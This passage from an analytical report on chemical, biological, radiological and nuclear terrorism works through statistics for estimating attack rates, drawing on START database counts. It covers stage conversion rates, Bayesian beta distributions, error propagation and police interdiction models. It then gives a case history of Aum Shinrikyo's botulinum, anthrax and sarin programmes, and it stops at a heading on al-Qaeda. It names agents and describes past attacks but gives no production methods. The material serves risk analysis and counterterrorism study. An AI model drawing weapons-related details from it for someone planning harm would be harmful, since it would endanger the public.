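| Nuclear | 18 | no figure given | – |
| All | 593 | 284 | 48% |

The radiological figure is a range because Binder gives it as 1.7 per cent of "all events" in a passage about attacks, so the percentage could be of all events or of attacks alone. The last radiological attack was in 2009. About half of the biological events involved toxins, and every biological attack since 2011 has used one. Toxins are poisons that living organisms produce, and they do not spread from person to person, so the database is of very little use for estimating the risk of a deliberate epidemic.

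Formal groups were behind 64 per cent of events, individuals behind 14 per cent and small independent cells behind 8 per cent, with the rest unknown. The share of events that reached an attack was 35 per cent for Islamist plotters (70 of 199), 68 per cent for left-wing ones (28 of 41), 9 per cent for right-wing ones (2 of 22) and 100 per cent for anti-abortion extremists (22 of 22). Binder's table lists this share as "success", but it includes attacks that hurt nobody. Some anti-abortion extremists presumably gave up or got caught too, and those plots are missing from the record.

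Location matters as much as ideology. In Iraq 42 of 52 events were attacks, compared with 49 of 125 in the United States. At least 122 of the 284 attacks happened during an active insurgency, and insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorist cells. The overall figure of 48 per cent averages very different situations, so it describes few plotters' circumstances well.

START counts 546 known deaths and at least 5,845 injuries from the attacks. These figures include only harm from the CBRN agent, not from any bullets or explosions in the same attacks. The attacks averaged about two deaths each, but most killed nobody.

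Events became much more common in the early 1990s and have mostly declined since about 2000. The last year with more than ten was 2017, so the 35-year average of 17 a year overstates the current rate. Attacks clustered in Japan in the early 1990s, when the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo was active, in Iraq in 2007, and during the rise of Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. All the attacks since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia.

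Plots that stopped short of an attack, by contrast, increased fairly steadily until 2005, then fell sharply, with smaller surges later. The last surge, from 2015 to 2020, included 36 plots and trailed the rise and fall of Islamic State's attacks by a year or two. Binder thinks these changes coincide with stronger law enforcement. If so, foiled plots may increase because the police are looking harder, and an analyst could mistake this for an increase in attempts.

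### How the definition of an attempt changes the rate

The American figures for 1990 to 2013 show how much depends on where an attempt begins.

| What counts as an attempt | Events in 24 years | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any plot, including talk | 88 | 3.7 |
| A search for material, successful or not | 53 to 88 | 2.2 to 3.7 |
| Possession of an agent | 53 | 2.2 |
| Use of an agent | 47 | 2.0 |

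The rate for searches is a range because the 35 lesser events include both talk and failed acquisition. Analysts would often like to start from the search stage, since a search for material is the first clear sign that someone is serious.

The rate under the broadest definition is less than twice the rate under the narrowest, which is surprising because far more people must talk about such weapons than use them. The gap is probably small because START can record talk only if it becomes public, and talk that no one acts on rarely does. Righetti found only three events labeled "proto-plot" among the biological cases, and thought that number was too low.

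Righetti counts an attempt only if someone puts in at least a month of serious, sustained effort, because the laboratory work he is concerned with takes at least that long. This definition is not simply stricter than the others, because it includes someone who spent half a year failing to make anything but excludes someone who stole an industrial chemical and released it the same week. It is also hard to apply to old cases, because a newspaper report of an arrest may not include how long the suspect had been working.

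The rate falls much further when the analyst also narrows the type of weapon and attacker. The 132 biological events amount to 3.8 a year. Righetti counts 48 by individuals between 1993 and 2024, or 1.5 a year, and 13 of those did not involve a toxin, or 0.4 a year. He then assumes that, over 30 years, about two people with science or engineering degrees would have tried to start an epidemic if the technology had been within reach. He bases this partly on case histories that the researcher Rose Hadshar compiled. That is 0.07 attempts a year, less than a fiftieth of the rate for all biological events.

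Unlike the others, the last of these steps depends on judgement. Anyone with the data can check how many events involved a toxin, but an analyst has to judge whether a particular plotter would have chosen a virus under other circumstances. There are so few cases that judging one plotter differently would change the rate by half.

### Older biological cases and recent criminal ones

In an older count cited by Righetti, W. Seth Carus found 14 cases in the twentieth century in which terrorists were interested in a biological weapon, and eight in which they acquired one. Fourteen cases in a century is 0.14 a year, about 1/27 of the rate in START's data. Biological plots may have become more common and better reported, but some of the gap is probably because START can enter several events for one group.

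The success rates differ as well. Eight of Carus's 14 cases (57 per cent) ended in acquisition, while 21 per cent of START's biological events reached an attack. These rates measure different stages, so they should not be equal. With only 14 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval around Carus's figure runs from about 29 to 82 per cent. The two records also overlap in the 1990s, so adding them together would count some plots twice.

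START's newest database covers crimes without an ideological motive. START researchers kept finding such cases while looking for terrorists, and noticed that many had caused, or could have caused, numerous casualties. The database so far contains 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, of which 48 were attacks or attempts. Individuals were responsible for 87 per cent of them.

These offenders injured more people per attack than the ideological ones did, though fewer in total. Their attacks caused at least 3,180 injuries and 64 deaths. That is 66 injuries per attack, compared with 21 in the main database, and 1.3 deaths per attack, compared with 1.9. These averages are rough. START deliberately added some noteworthy earlier cases, which probably raises the averages, and other cases have no injury figures. For example, one criminal group released an irritant chemical in Hawaiian nightclubs five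 times, and even a long trial did not establish how many people it had hurt.

Many of the criminals did not intend to cause so much harm, and Binder attributes some of the largest tolls to ignorance or indifference. Intent to cause mass casualties may therefore not always be the first stage, since an offender may intend only to ruin a business rival and still injure a crowd.

START's database of 541 identified offenders and plotters from 1932 to 2024 supports the finding that criminals can be as dangerous as terrorists. Twelve people in the database carried out plots that killed five or more people each, 203 in total, and all twelve had criminal motives. Only one of the twelve was known to have an advanced education. But education is unknown in 393 cases across the database, so the data are not enough to determine how much training an attacker needs.

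Biological weapons also appear more important when people are counted instead of events. They feature in 22 per cent of events in the main database, but 45 per cent of the people in the second database were drawn to them. This is partly because the second database includes criminals and leaves out anyone the authorities never identified.

Estimating the rate of mass-casualty attacks from any motive requires the criminal cases too. The main database omits four of the five toxin attacks on American presidents since 2012 because they were plainly criminal. But adding the 71 criminal events to the main database's 593 would be misleading, because the criminal database covers roughly ten years and the main one covers 35. Comparing yearly counts is fairer. The criminal database has up to seven events a year, while the main one has had no more than ten in any year since 2017, so crimes may account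 for a large part of recent activity.

### Two discrepancies in the published figures

Righetti writes that terrorists made 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 (45 per cent) succeeded. Binder's slightly larger version of the database has 593 events, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. Plotters need a weapon before they can attack, so they must have acquired something in at least those 284 cases, and also in any where they obtained an agent but never used it. Acquisitions should therefore outnumber attacks, but Righetti's count of 263 acquisitions is lower than Binder's count of 284 attacks or attempted attacks.

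The 263 are most likely uses. Righetti's figures for biological weapons, 26 successes in 130 attempts, are almost identical to Binder's 28 attacks in 132 events. *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents turn to CBRN weapons, gives 224 uses in 517 cases for the version of the data that ends in 2017. The share is 43, 45 and 48 per cent in the three sets of figures, which looks like one category growing as START updated the data.

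Binder has only 12 more events than Righetti but 21 more attacks, so new events alone can't easily account for the difference in attacks. START may have recoded some older plots, or Righetti may have left out attempted attacks in which the weapon was never released.

If this explanation is right, 45 per cent is too low an estimate of the share of plotters who acquire a weapon. In the American data, there were six cases of possession without use for every 47 attacks. The same ratio worldwide would add about 36 acquisitions to the 284 and raise the share to 54 per cent. This is a rough guess, because it applies one country's ratio to all the others. It would probably change Righetti's own risk estimate only modestly, because he used several other comparisons and then adjusted the result upwards by judgement.

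The second discrepancy is in Binder's report, which gives the share of attacks known to have killed someone as 65 of 284, or 31.3 per cent. But 65 is 22.9 per cent of 284, and 31.3 per cent would be 89 attacks. Leaving out the 28 attacks with an unknown number of deaths raises the share only to 25.4 per cent, so it doesn't explain the discrepancy. The report's corresponding figure for injuries, 159 attacks or 56 per cent, is correct.

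One of the two numbers must be wrong, and nothing in the report shows which. The count of 65 is the more cautious choice. If all 28 uncertain attacks were fatal, the total would be 93, or 33 per cent. The range from 65 to 93 includes the 89 attacks implied by the printed percentage.

### Stage counts

The table below gives cumulative counts, so an event in one row is also counted in every row above it. The attack counts include attempted attacks, and the biological figures come from rounded percentages. A dash means neither Binder nor Ackerman and colleagues give a count.

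Of the 309 events that never became attacks, START knows of 32 that the plotters abandoned. Binder does not divide the other 277 among interdiction, failed acquisition and possession without use. He also does not say how many attacks passed any casualty threshold, so the last row repeats the "handful" from the earlier review of CBRN terrorism.

| Stage reached | All events, 1990–2024 | Biological events, 1990–2024 | American events, 1990–2013 |
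|---|---|---|---|
| Intent (any recorded plot) | 593 | 132 | 88 |
| Acquisition | at least 284 | at least 28 | 53 |
| Production | – | – | – |
| Use (attack or attempted attack) | 284 | 28 | 47 |
| Use with known injuries | 159 | – | – |
| Use with known deaths | 65 (possibly up to 93) | – | – |
| Mass casualties | a handful | – | – |

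## Calculating conversion rates from stage counts

In START's main database, 48 per cent of the recorded plots (284 of 593) reached an attack or attempted attack. Before multiplying a rate like this by others, an analyst needs to know how far off it could be. The analyst can estimate this with standard statistical methods if the cases are independent and share one underlying rate. Plots often meet neither condition, because plotters differ in skill and some try more than once.

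### One conversion rate

An analyst can treat each case that reaches a stage as a trial that either passes or fails, and describe the unknown pass rate with a beta distribution. This is a curve over all rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape, and they work like a running tally of successes and failures. After s new successes and f new failures, the analyst adds them to the tally:

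Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + f), with mean (a + s)/(a + b + s + f)

An analyst with no prior view can start from Beta(1, 1), which makes every rate equally likely. Of the 132 biological events, 28 reached the attack stage and 104 did not. The updated distribution is Beta(29, 105), which has a mean of 29/134, or 21.6 per cent, and a 95 per cent credible interval from 15 to 29 per cent. The table applies the same calculation to other groups of events that Binder lists.

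| Events | Reached attack | Simple share | Mean of the beta distribution | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 284 of 593 | 47.9% | 47.9% | 44–52% |
| Biological | 28 of 132 | 21.2% | 21.6% | 15–29% |
| Right-wing | 2 of 22 | 9.1% | 12.5% | 3–28% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 of 22 | 100% | 95.8% | 85–99.9% |

With hundreds of cases, the beta distribution and simple division give nearly the same estimate. With 22 cases they differ, and the beta distribution is more sensible for the anti-abortion events because it allows for a future plot failing. It also provides an estimate for a stage that nobody has yet passed.

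The starting tally matters more when there are few cases. Suppose an analyst treats the worldwide rate of 48 per cent as a reasonable guide to any group and gives it the weight of ten cases. The starting distribution is then Beta(4.8, 5.2). The estimate for biological events rises only from 21.6 to 23 per cent, but the estimate for right-wing events rises from 12.5 to 21 per cent. Whether the worldwide rate deserves the weight of ten cases or of two is a judgment that no formula can settle.

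### Multiplying the stages

Reliability engineers have long done the same calculation for machines whose components are connected in series. Such a machine works only if every component works, just as an attack succeeds only if the plotters pass every stage. Leemis treats tests of a single component as pass-or-fail trials and uses a beta distribution for a component with no earlier test results. *Bayesian Confidence Intervals for Independent Series or Prallele System from Binomial Component* (Miyamura, 1978) gives every component a beta distribution and derives the distribution for the whole system. The exact calculation is awkward, so *Approximate Confidence Limits for a Product of Independent Positive Random Variables* (Bache) offers a simpler approximation and applies it to data from anti-submarine exercises.

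An analyst can avoid most of this work by running a simulation that draws one value at random from each stage's distribution, multiplies the values together and repeats this many thousands of times. The range spanned by the middle 95 per cent of the products is the 95 per cent credible interval.

In the American events from 1990 to 2013, for example, plotters obtained an agent in 53 of 88 plots and used it in 47. With a uniform prior, the acquisition rate has a mean of 60 per cent (interval 50 to 70 per cent), and the rate of use after acquisition has a mean of 87 per cent (77 to 95 per cent). Their product has a mean of 52 per cent (about 42 to 63 per cent). Multiplying the two lower limits together, and then the two upper limits, would give 38 to 66 per cent, which is too wide because both rates are unlikely to be near the same extreme at once.

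A shortcut shows which stage contributes most of the uncertainty. If n cases reach a stage and s of them pass it, the squared relative error of the conversion rate is approximately

1/s − 1/n

The relative error is the standard error divided by the estimate, so a value of 0.1 means the estimate is typically off by about 10 per cent. For a plain count of N events, the squared relative error is 1/N. When the errors are independent and fairly small, the squared relative error of a product is the sum of the squared relative errors of its factors.

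The following table applies this to the worldwide data. The last step assumes, for illustration, that the handful of mass-casualty attacks numbered five.

| Term | Estimate | Squared relative error | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per year (593/35) | 16.9 | 0.0017 | 1% |
| Reached an attack (284/593) | 0.479 | 0.0018 | 1% |
| Killed someone (65/284) | 0.229 | 0.0119 | 6% |
| Caused mass casualties (5/65) | 0.077 | 0.1846 | 92% |
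| Product | 0.143 a year | 0.2000 | 100% |

The relative error of the final rate is the square root of 0.2, or 44.7 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the last step. Knowing the first two terms exactly would reduce the error only to 44.3 per cent. Even years of searching for forgotten plots would therefore barely improve the precision of this estimate, although the plots might be valuable for other reasons.

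Starting every stage from a uniform distribution also makes the estimated attack rate depend on the number of stages. Each distribution has a mean of one half, so the implied starting success rate is 25 per cent for a path with two stages and about 3 per cent for a path with five. This hardly matters when there are many cases at every stage, but when several stages have almost none, an analyst could lower the estimate just by dividing the same path into more stages.

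### Why the earlier counts cancel out

The first three terms in the table give the rate of fatal attacks:

(593/35) × (284/593) × (65/284) = 65/35, or about 1.9 a year

As in the invented example of 300 attempts, the earlier counts cancel and leave only the direct count.

The uncertainty cancels in the same way. The squared relative errors of the three terms are

1/593 + (1/284 − 1/593) + (1/65 − 1/284) = 1/65

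This is the squared relative error of a plain count of 65, so multiplying the stages has not made the estimate more precise. If plots begin at random at a steady average rate, and each has the same fixed chance of becoming a fatal attack, then fatal attacks also occur at random at a steady average rate. That rate is the product of the initial rate and the conversion rates. Once the analyst knows the final count, the earlier counts add no information about this product.

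Using beta distributions for both conversion rates, with uniform priors, only changes the estimate from 1.86 to 1.87 fatal attacks a year, and this difference comes entirely from the counts the priors add. Missing casualty figures matter much more. The 65 known fatal attacks in 35 years give a 95 per cent interval of about 1.4 to 2.4 a year, but if all 28 attacks with an unknown number of deaths were also fatal, the rate would be 2.7.

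Only a later-stage conversion rate from outside the record can improve on the direct count. Suppose good evidence showed that 30 of 300 fatal attacks of other kinds caused mass casualties. Applying that 10 per cent to the 65 fatal CBRN attacks gives 0.19 mass-casualty attacks a year, with a relative error of 21 per cent instead of the direct count's 45 per cent. But if the true figure for CBRN attacks were 5 per cent, the estimate would be twice the true rate, and no one could detect the mistake from the calculation.

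In this example, the 528 events without known deaths still do not contribute to the estimate, but they would if the borrowed rate covered more of the stages leading to mass casualties. With an outside estimate of the chance that an attack causes mass casualties, the analyst could use all 284 attacks, and the relative error from counting them would be 6 per cent. With an outside estimate of that chance for a recorded plot, the analyst could use all 593 events, and the error would be 4 per cent. Using more of the record in this way makes the answer depend more on the borrowed rate.

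Nuclear regulators rely on plant models for nearly all of the path from precursor to accident. To calculate the uncertainty, Wheatley and colleagues treat the number of precursors as a random count and each precursor's probability as a separate random draw between zero and one. Under those assumptions, each additional precursor makes the estimate steadier. But an error that affects the whole plant model shifts every probability in the same direction, so it does not average out, however many precursors the regulators analyse.

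### Three ways to leave a stage

A pass rate hides the reason why the other cases failed. Plotters may abandon the plot, the police may interdict it, or the plotters may lack the skill to continue. It is often convenient to treat the outcomes as competitors, with whichever happens first deciding the case. If the chance of each outcome stays constant from month to month, then

conversion rate = chance of advancing / (chance of advancing + chance of abandonment + chance of interdiction)

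In an invented example, each month 2 per cent of the plots at a stage advance, the plotters abandon 5 per cent, and the police stop 3 per cent.

| Situation | Advance | Abandonment | Interdiction | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 5% | 3% | 20% |
| Police stop plots twice as fast | 2% | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| Police stop none | 2% | 5% | 0% | 29% |
| Plotters advance twice as fast | 4% | 5% | 3% | 33% |

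Without the police, the conversion rate rises by less than the 30 percentage points of plots they used to stop, because the plotters would have abandoned most of those plots later. When plotters advance twice as fast, the rate rises but less than doubles. A change in one outcome always affects the shares of the others, so an analyst needs separate data on all three to predict its effect.

Edward Kaplan, a management scientist at Yale who has studied the competition between police and plotters, identified 35 plots against Americans that ended between September 2001 and June 2011 (*Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, 2012). Almost all involved conventional weapons. Twenty-eight ended in arrest and seven in an attempted or completed attack, a ratio of 4:1, so 80 per cent were detected. *Modeling terrorism* (2014), a blog post from IIASA, an international research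 institute in Austria, describes a version of Kaplan's model in which doubling the number of FBI agents raises the detection rate only from 80 to 89 per cent. Kaplan's counts agree with this result. If twice as many agents find plots twice as fast, the ratio of arrests to attacks rises from 4:1 to 8:1, which is a detection rate of eight ninths, or 89 per cent.

The 20 per cent figure for plots that ended in an attack overstates the conversion rate from intent to attack, because Kaplan left out plots that fizzled out on their own. If as many plots had fizzled out as had ended in arrest, the share ending in an attack would have been 7 of 63, or 11 per cent. Even among the plots Kaplan counted, seven attacks in 35 are compatible with a rate from 8 to 37 per cent.

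It is also hard to know what the arrested plotters would have done if they had not been arrested. IIASA describes a man who parked a van beside the New York Federal Reserve Bank in 2012 and tried to set off what he believed was a 1,000-pound bomb. FBI agents posing as fellow jihadists had given him a fake. He clearly intended to attack, but it is unknown whether he could have obtained a real bomb. Kaplan's figures suggest that other arrested plotters may also have been far from an attack. The average plot lasted 270 days. If the chances of arrest and attack were constant over time, plots with no police interference would have taken 3.7 years on average to reach an attack. That average may be so long because the arrests included a few very slow or hopeless plots, rather than because a typical plot would take nearly four years.

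Durations matter for the counts as well. Kaplan estimates that 95 per cent of plots last between 33 and 750 days, so some of those under way in the last two years of any record have not yet had time to succeed or fail. Counting them as failures makes the conversion rate too low. A count of plots in progress at one moment also differs from the number that begin each year. The two are linked by a simple rule:

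plots in progress = new plots per year × average duration in years

Kaplan could date the start of 30 of the 35 plots. These began at a rate of about 3.06 a year and lasted 0.74 years on average, which gives 2.26 plots in progress at any time. Adjusting for the five plots he could not date raises this to 2.64. An analyst who mistook the number of active plots for the number of new plots a year would understate the attempt rate by about a quarter.

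In an earlier model, from Kaplan's *Terror Queues* (2010), the conversion rate depends on the number of attempts. The model treats undercover agents as staff serving a queue, and plots as customers who try to avoid detection. In the worked example, plotters begin 100 plots a year and need a year on average to carry one out. There are 30 agents, and each plot they infiltrate occupies one of them for three months. On average, 15 agents are busy and 40 plots are undetected. The agents stop 60 per cent of plots, leaving 40 attacks a year.

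In Kaplan's equations, doubling the number of new plots to 200 a year overloads the agents. About 22 of them are busy, so fewer are free to search, and the share of plots they stop falls to 44 per cent. Attacks nearly triple, from 40 to about 112 a year. The basic identity still holds, but only with a new conversion rate. An analyst who kept the old rate would predict 80 attacks.

The outcomes can also affect each other through the attackers' choices. *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) represents a plot as a path through a network, in which attackers weigh different targets against abandoning the plot. In such a model, making one target harder to attack may lead the attackers to give up or switch to another target. The simple formula with fixed monthly chances cannot represent that choice.

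### A simulation of CBRN plots

*Modeling Terrorist Attack Cycles as a Stochastic Process* (Clark and Guarrieri, 2020) applies the idea of competing outcomes to CBRN weapons. Each simulated plot begins with an adversary who already intends to pursue a CBRN weapon. The later stages include planning, choosing a type of weapon, preparing it and using it. At each stage, a random draw determines whether the adversary advances, stays at that stage, abandons the plot or gets caught. The probabilities come from the 517 events in an earlier version of START's database, and the program repeats the simulation many times.

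Clark and Guarrieri wanted to know which weapons different kinds of perpetrator pursue, how likely they are to acquire or use one, and where their plots usually end. Some kinds of perpetrator were responsible for few events (cults, for example, for 43 of the 517), so Clark and Guarrieri used all the events in each simulation and gave more weight to those that matched the perpetrator they were simulating.

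Clark and Guarrieri set both of the values that determine the weights to 50, which appears to give the matching and non-matching events equal total weight. Each cult event would then count about 11 times as much as any other event. In Binder's later data, 27 of 44 cult events (61 per cent) reached an attack, compared with 257 of the 549 others (47 per cent). Weighting the two groups equally gives an estimate of 54 per cent for cults. This estimate is more stable than one based on cults alone, but it assumes that other perpetrators are a fairly good guide to cults. Clark and Guarrieri acknowledge that other researchers might choose a different ratio.

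They found correlations between the type of perpetrator, the type of weapon and the outcome, which is useful evidence against applying one conversion rate to every plot. But the simulated success rates closely match the probabilities that went into the model, as they should when a simulation runs many times. The simulation makes a long chain of outcomes easier to follow without adding evidence about late stages that few plotters have reached.

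Some coding decisions limit what the model can show. Clark and Guarrieri recorded a plot as abandoned if the adversary tried and failed to make a viable weapon, because the police had not stopped the plot and it could not continue. The abandonment rate therefore combines failures through lack of skill with decisions to give up. An analyst would need to separate the two to find out what would happen if plotters became more skilled.

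The model also assumes that an adversary pursues one agent at a time, but plotters explored both chemical and biological agents in 51 of the 593 events in Binder's version. Finally, everyone in the data had at least shown interest in CBRN weapons, so the model cannot estimate how many terrorists in general would turn to them. Clark and Guarrieri caution against applying the results to other adversaries.

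### Groups of unequal skill

Suppose that 100 groups try to pass two stages. Ninety are weak and have a 0.1 chance of passing each stage, while ten are strong and have a 0.9 chance. At the first stage, nine weak groups and nine strong ones pass, so the pooled rate is 0.18. If all 100 groups could attempt the second stage directly, 18 would pass it too. Multiplying the two pooled rates gives a prediction of about three successes (100 × 0.18 × 0.18).

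The correct answer is nine. Only 0.9 of the weak groups can be expected to pass both stages, but 8.1 of the strong ones can. The groups that reach the second stage are half strong and half weak, so their chance of passing it is 0.5 instead of 0.18. In general,

average of (p₁ × p₂) = average p₁ × average p₂ + covariance of p₁ and p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are a group's chances at the two stages. The covariance is positive if groups that do well at one stage also tend to do well at the other. In this example, it adds 5.8 successes to the 3.2 that the pooled rates predict.

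An analyst with a complete record would avoid this error even without noticing the difference in skill, because the record would show 18 groups at the second stage and nine successes, and 100 × 18/100 × 9/18 = 9. The error arises when the analyst takes the second rate from a broader population, such as everyone who has tried a similar technical task. Precursor counts can improve the estimate of the final rate only with outside evidence about a later stage, so this error is most likely in the cases where the method is supposed to help.

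The number of stages determines which groups matter most.

| Stages to pass | Weak groups that succeed | Strong groups that succeed | Total | Prediction from pooled rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 0.6 |

*Who Should We Fear More*, a study of biological risks, finds the same pattern in a more general model, where weak actors far outnumber powerful ones and the chance of passing each step rises with an actor's power along an S-shaped curve. When there are many steps, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, a weaker actor can quickly become more likely. In the table, going from three stages to one raises the weak groups' share of successes from about 1 per cent to half.

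A change in the mix of groups can also mislead an analyst watching for trends. If another 90 weak groups appeared, the number of attempts would rise from 100 to 190, but the expected number passing both stages would rise only from 9 to 9.9. Applying the old success rate would give 17. The differences between ideologies in Binder's data are large enough to make this a practical concern. Among ideologies with more than 20 recorded events, the share of events that reached an attack ranges from 9 per cent for right-wing plotters to 100 per cent for anti-abortion extremists. Some of that spread reflects the choice of weapon and how the cases became public, so it is not a direct measure of skill.

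Cox (2009) made a related criticism of the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", which US agencies used to decide which infrastructure to protect against terrorists. The formula does not adjust for correlations among its three components. For example, if attackers prefer targets that are both vulnerable and important, multiplying the average threat, vulnerability and consequence understates the risk.

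The analyst's errors can be correlated even if the groups are all equally skilled. If two conversion rates each have a relative error of 30 per cent, the relative error of their product is about 42 per cent when the errors are independent, but 60 per cent when both come from the same source, such as one expert who is too pessimistic about everything. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (Yi and Bier, 1998) addresses this problem for accidents. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one, with a chosen degree of dependence between them. Yi and Bier note that precursors are a rich source of information on how systems depend on each other, but that analysts can use this information properly only if their prior distributions allow for dependence.

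### Repeated tries by one group

The identity works for groups that try several times if the attempt rate and the conversion rates use the same unit. Suppose two new groups appear each year, each makes five attempts, and 8 per cent of attempts end in an attack. The expected rate is 2 × 5 × 0.08 = 0.8 attacks a year. An analyst who counted new groups but used the conversion rate for single attempts would get 0.16, a fifth of the correct figure.

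Within one stage, a second try resembles the competition between outcomes. If a group has a 20 per cent chance of passing on each try, a 40 per cent chance of stopping for good and a 40 per cent chance of trying again, its chance of eventually passing is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one in three

A database may record a CBRN plot as abandoned even though the plotters went on to plan another attack. According to Binder, at least 12 of the 32 CBRN plots that plotters are known to have abandoned led to a conventional plot. An estimate of CBRN attacks can treat those cases as ended, unless the plotters later returned to CBRN weapons, as the Sydney cell did, but an estimate of mass-casualty attacks with any weapon has to treat them as continuing.

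Repeated tries also make the data less informative than they appear. The group in China to which the government attributed 22 events in 1998 carried out at least 21 attacks. Without that group, the share of events worldwide that reached an attack falls from 48 to 46 per cent. The change in the share is small, but the interval around it also needs correcting. A standard adjustment divides the number of events by

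1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of events per group and r measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With 100 events from 20 groups, five events each and r at 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the record is worth only about 33 independent events. A credible interval calculated from all 100 would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

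1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 10 per cent chance per try, five tries give a 41 per cent chance of success. The formula fails for a pool of unequal groups, because repeated failures are a sign that a group is weak. If the same 90 weak groups and ten strong ones each get five tries at a single stage, the pooled rate of 0.18 predicts that 63 groups will succeed at least once. The correct figure is 47, because most of the strong groups would have succeeded on the first try. Pooling groups of unequal skill therefore makes the estimate too low across successive stages and too high across repeated tries, and the two errors should not be expected to cancel.

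## The Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda programmes as data points

Researchers know enough about Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda to follow their weapons programmes from stage to stage. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released biological agents dozens of times between 1990 and 1995 without making anyone ill, as far as is known, and killed 22 people with chemical ones. Al-Qaeda, the Islamist network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, sought biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from its base in Afghanistan but never caused mass casualties with any of them. Analysts often use both cases as evidence of how likely such attacks are, but the effect on a conversion rate depends heavily on how they count them.

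### How Aum came to want such weapons

The fullest account of Aum's programmes comes from Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*. They list 25 interviews with current and former members between 2008 and 2012, 20 of them with the prisoners Masami Tsuchiya, the group's leading chemist, and Tomomasa Nakagawa, its leader's doctor. The prison limited each interview to an hour and allowed no recordings. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to take part, so the account of its failures comes mostly from colleagues who did not fully understand his work. Between their first and second editions, Danzig and colleagues changed their minds about whether Aum's chemical weapons factory had ever produced anything. A database coder working from newspapers, with less access than these researchers had, can also be wrong about whether a group reached production.

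Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. It had about 1,300 members in 1987 and 4,000 by the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. Its leaders turned to violence gradually. In February 1989 they killed a member who wanted to leave, and in November they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. While planning the lawyer's murder, Asahara asked what the strongest poison was, and a follower suggested botulinum. They had none, so they used other means.

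In February 1990 Aum ran 25 candidates for parliament, spent about $7 million on the campaign, and won no seats. Asahara then ordered his followers to obtain the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin. Aum therefore formed the intent to use a biological weapon between November 1989 and the spring of 1990, first for one murder and then for attacks on the public, which is a clearer starting point than most plots in any database have.

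### The biological releases

Nakagawa estimated that, from March to July 1990, Aum made 20 to 40 releases of material it believed contained botulinum toxin. The intended targets included parliament, the imperial palace, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the group noticed the releases. One member fell into a tank of the material and showed no symptoms.

The programme stopped that autumn because of an unrelated investigation. In October the police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The others expected a raid, so they dismantled the biological and chemical facilities, and the legal dispute then took up much of the leaders' time. Biological work resumed only in 1992. The police had interrupted a weapons programme they did not know about, and a researcher coding events who saw only the fraud case would have no reason to record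 an interdiction.

Endo's team then turned to anthrax. In the summer of 1993 they released material from a building in Tokyo, and neighbours complained about the smell. Bleek reports that the police collected samples but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack in 1995. Aum moved the work to the countryside and made perhaps 10 to 20 more releases from trucks in July and August. These failed as well, because the bacteria came from a harmless strain used in vaccines. Asahara lost confidence in biological weapons, though his followers made three more small attempts with botulinum. The last was at a Tokyo underground station on 15 March 1995, five days before the sarin attack.

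The sources disagree about whether Aum ever acquired a biological weapon. Danzig and colleagues leave open whether Endo had a dangerous strain at some point and lost it, or never had one. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, states that Aum had only vaccine strains of anthrax and no culture that could produce botulinum toxin. He adds that many reports, some in professional journals, wrongly stated that Aum had made the toxin. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* traces how such errors spread from one publication to the next.

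### The sarin attacks

Aum had started work on chemical weapons in 1990, at the site it cleared after the arrests. It tried again in 1993, and by July Tsuchiya had made a small quantity of sarin. The group used it that November and December against the leader of a rival religious movement. He survived both attempts, and in the second the attackers badly poisoned one of their own men.

On 27 June 1994 Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were about to rule on a case involving the group. The judges survived, but eight other people died. Danzig and colleagues report 200 injured, while *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, gives about 140, based on trial records. The police suspected one of the people poisoned by the gas, because they found weedkiller in his home.

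Asahara wanted to produce sarin on an industrial scale, so Aum built a factory that employed about 100 members. The United Nations later valued the factory and its contents at $30 million. The factory had accidents and leaks but never produced sarin, so every attack relied on what a few people could make in a laboratory. Nakagawa believed that the group would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years.

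After one of these accidents, in November 1994, police took soil samples near the factory and found traces of sarin production. A newspaper published the finding on 1 January 1995. Aum's leaders expected a raid and had most of their chemical weapons destroyed. Japan had no law against making poison gas, so the police planned a raid over a kidnapping instead, for 22 March. Aum learned of the plan and attacked the Tokyo underground two days before the raid, with a hurriedly made and much weaker batch of sarin.

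The attack killed 13 people. The number of injured depends on the definition. Danzig and colleagues count 6,252, most of them included because they sought compensation, but think only several hundred suffered serious physical injury. The Ministry of Justice counts more than 5,800 people who received benefits.

This difference also affects worldwide averages. START's main database has at least 5,845 injuries from all 284 attacks since 1990, an average of about 21 per attack. START must use a narrower count for Tokyo than the ministry does, because the ministry's figure would leave fewer than 50 injuries for all the other attacks, and Matsumoto alone had about 140. With the broadest count, the Tokyo injuries alone would average 22 across the 284 attacks, slightly more than START's average with every attack's injuries included.

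The end of Aum's programme is difficult to fit into a model in which plotters advance, give up or get caught. The prospect of a raid deprived Aum of its better sarin, which probably saved many lives, but it also triggered the attack. An analyst who assumes that interdiction only removes plots would miss this second effect.

### Al-Qaeda's three efforts before the war

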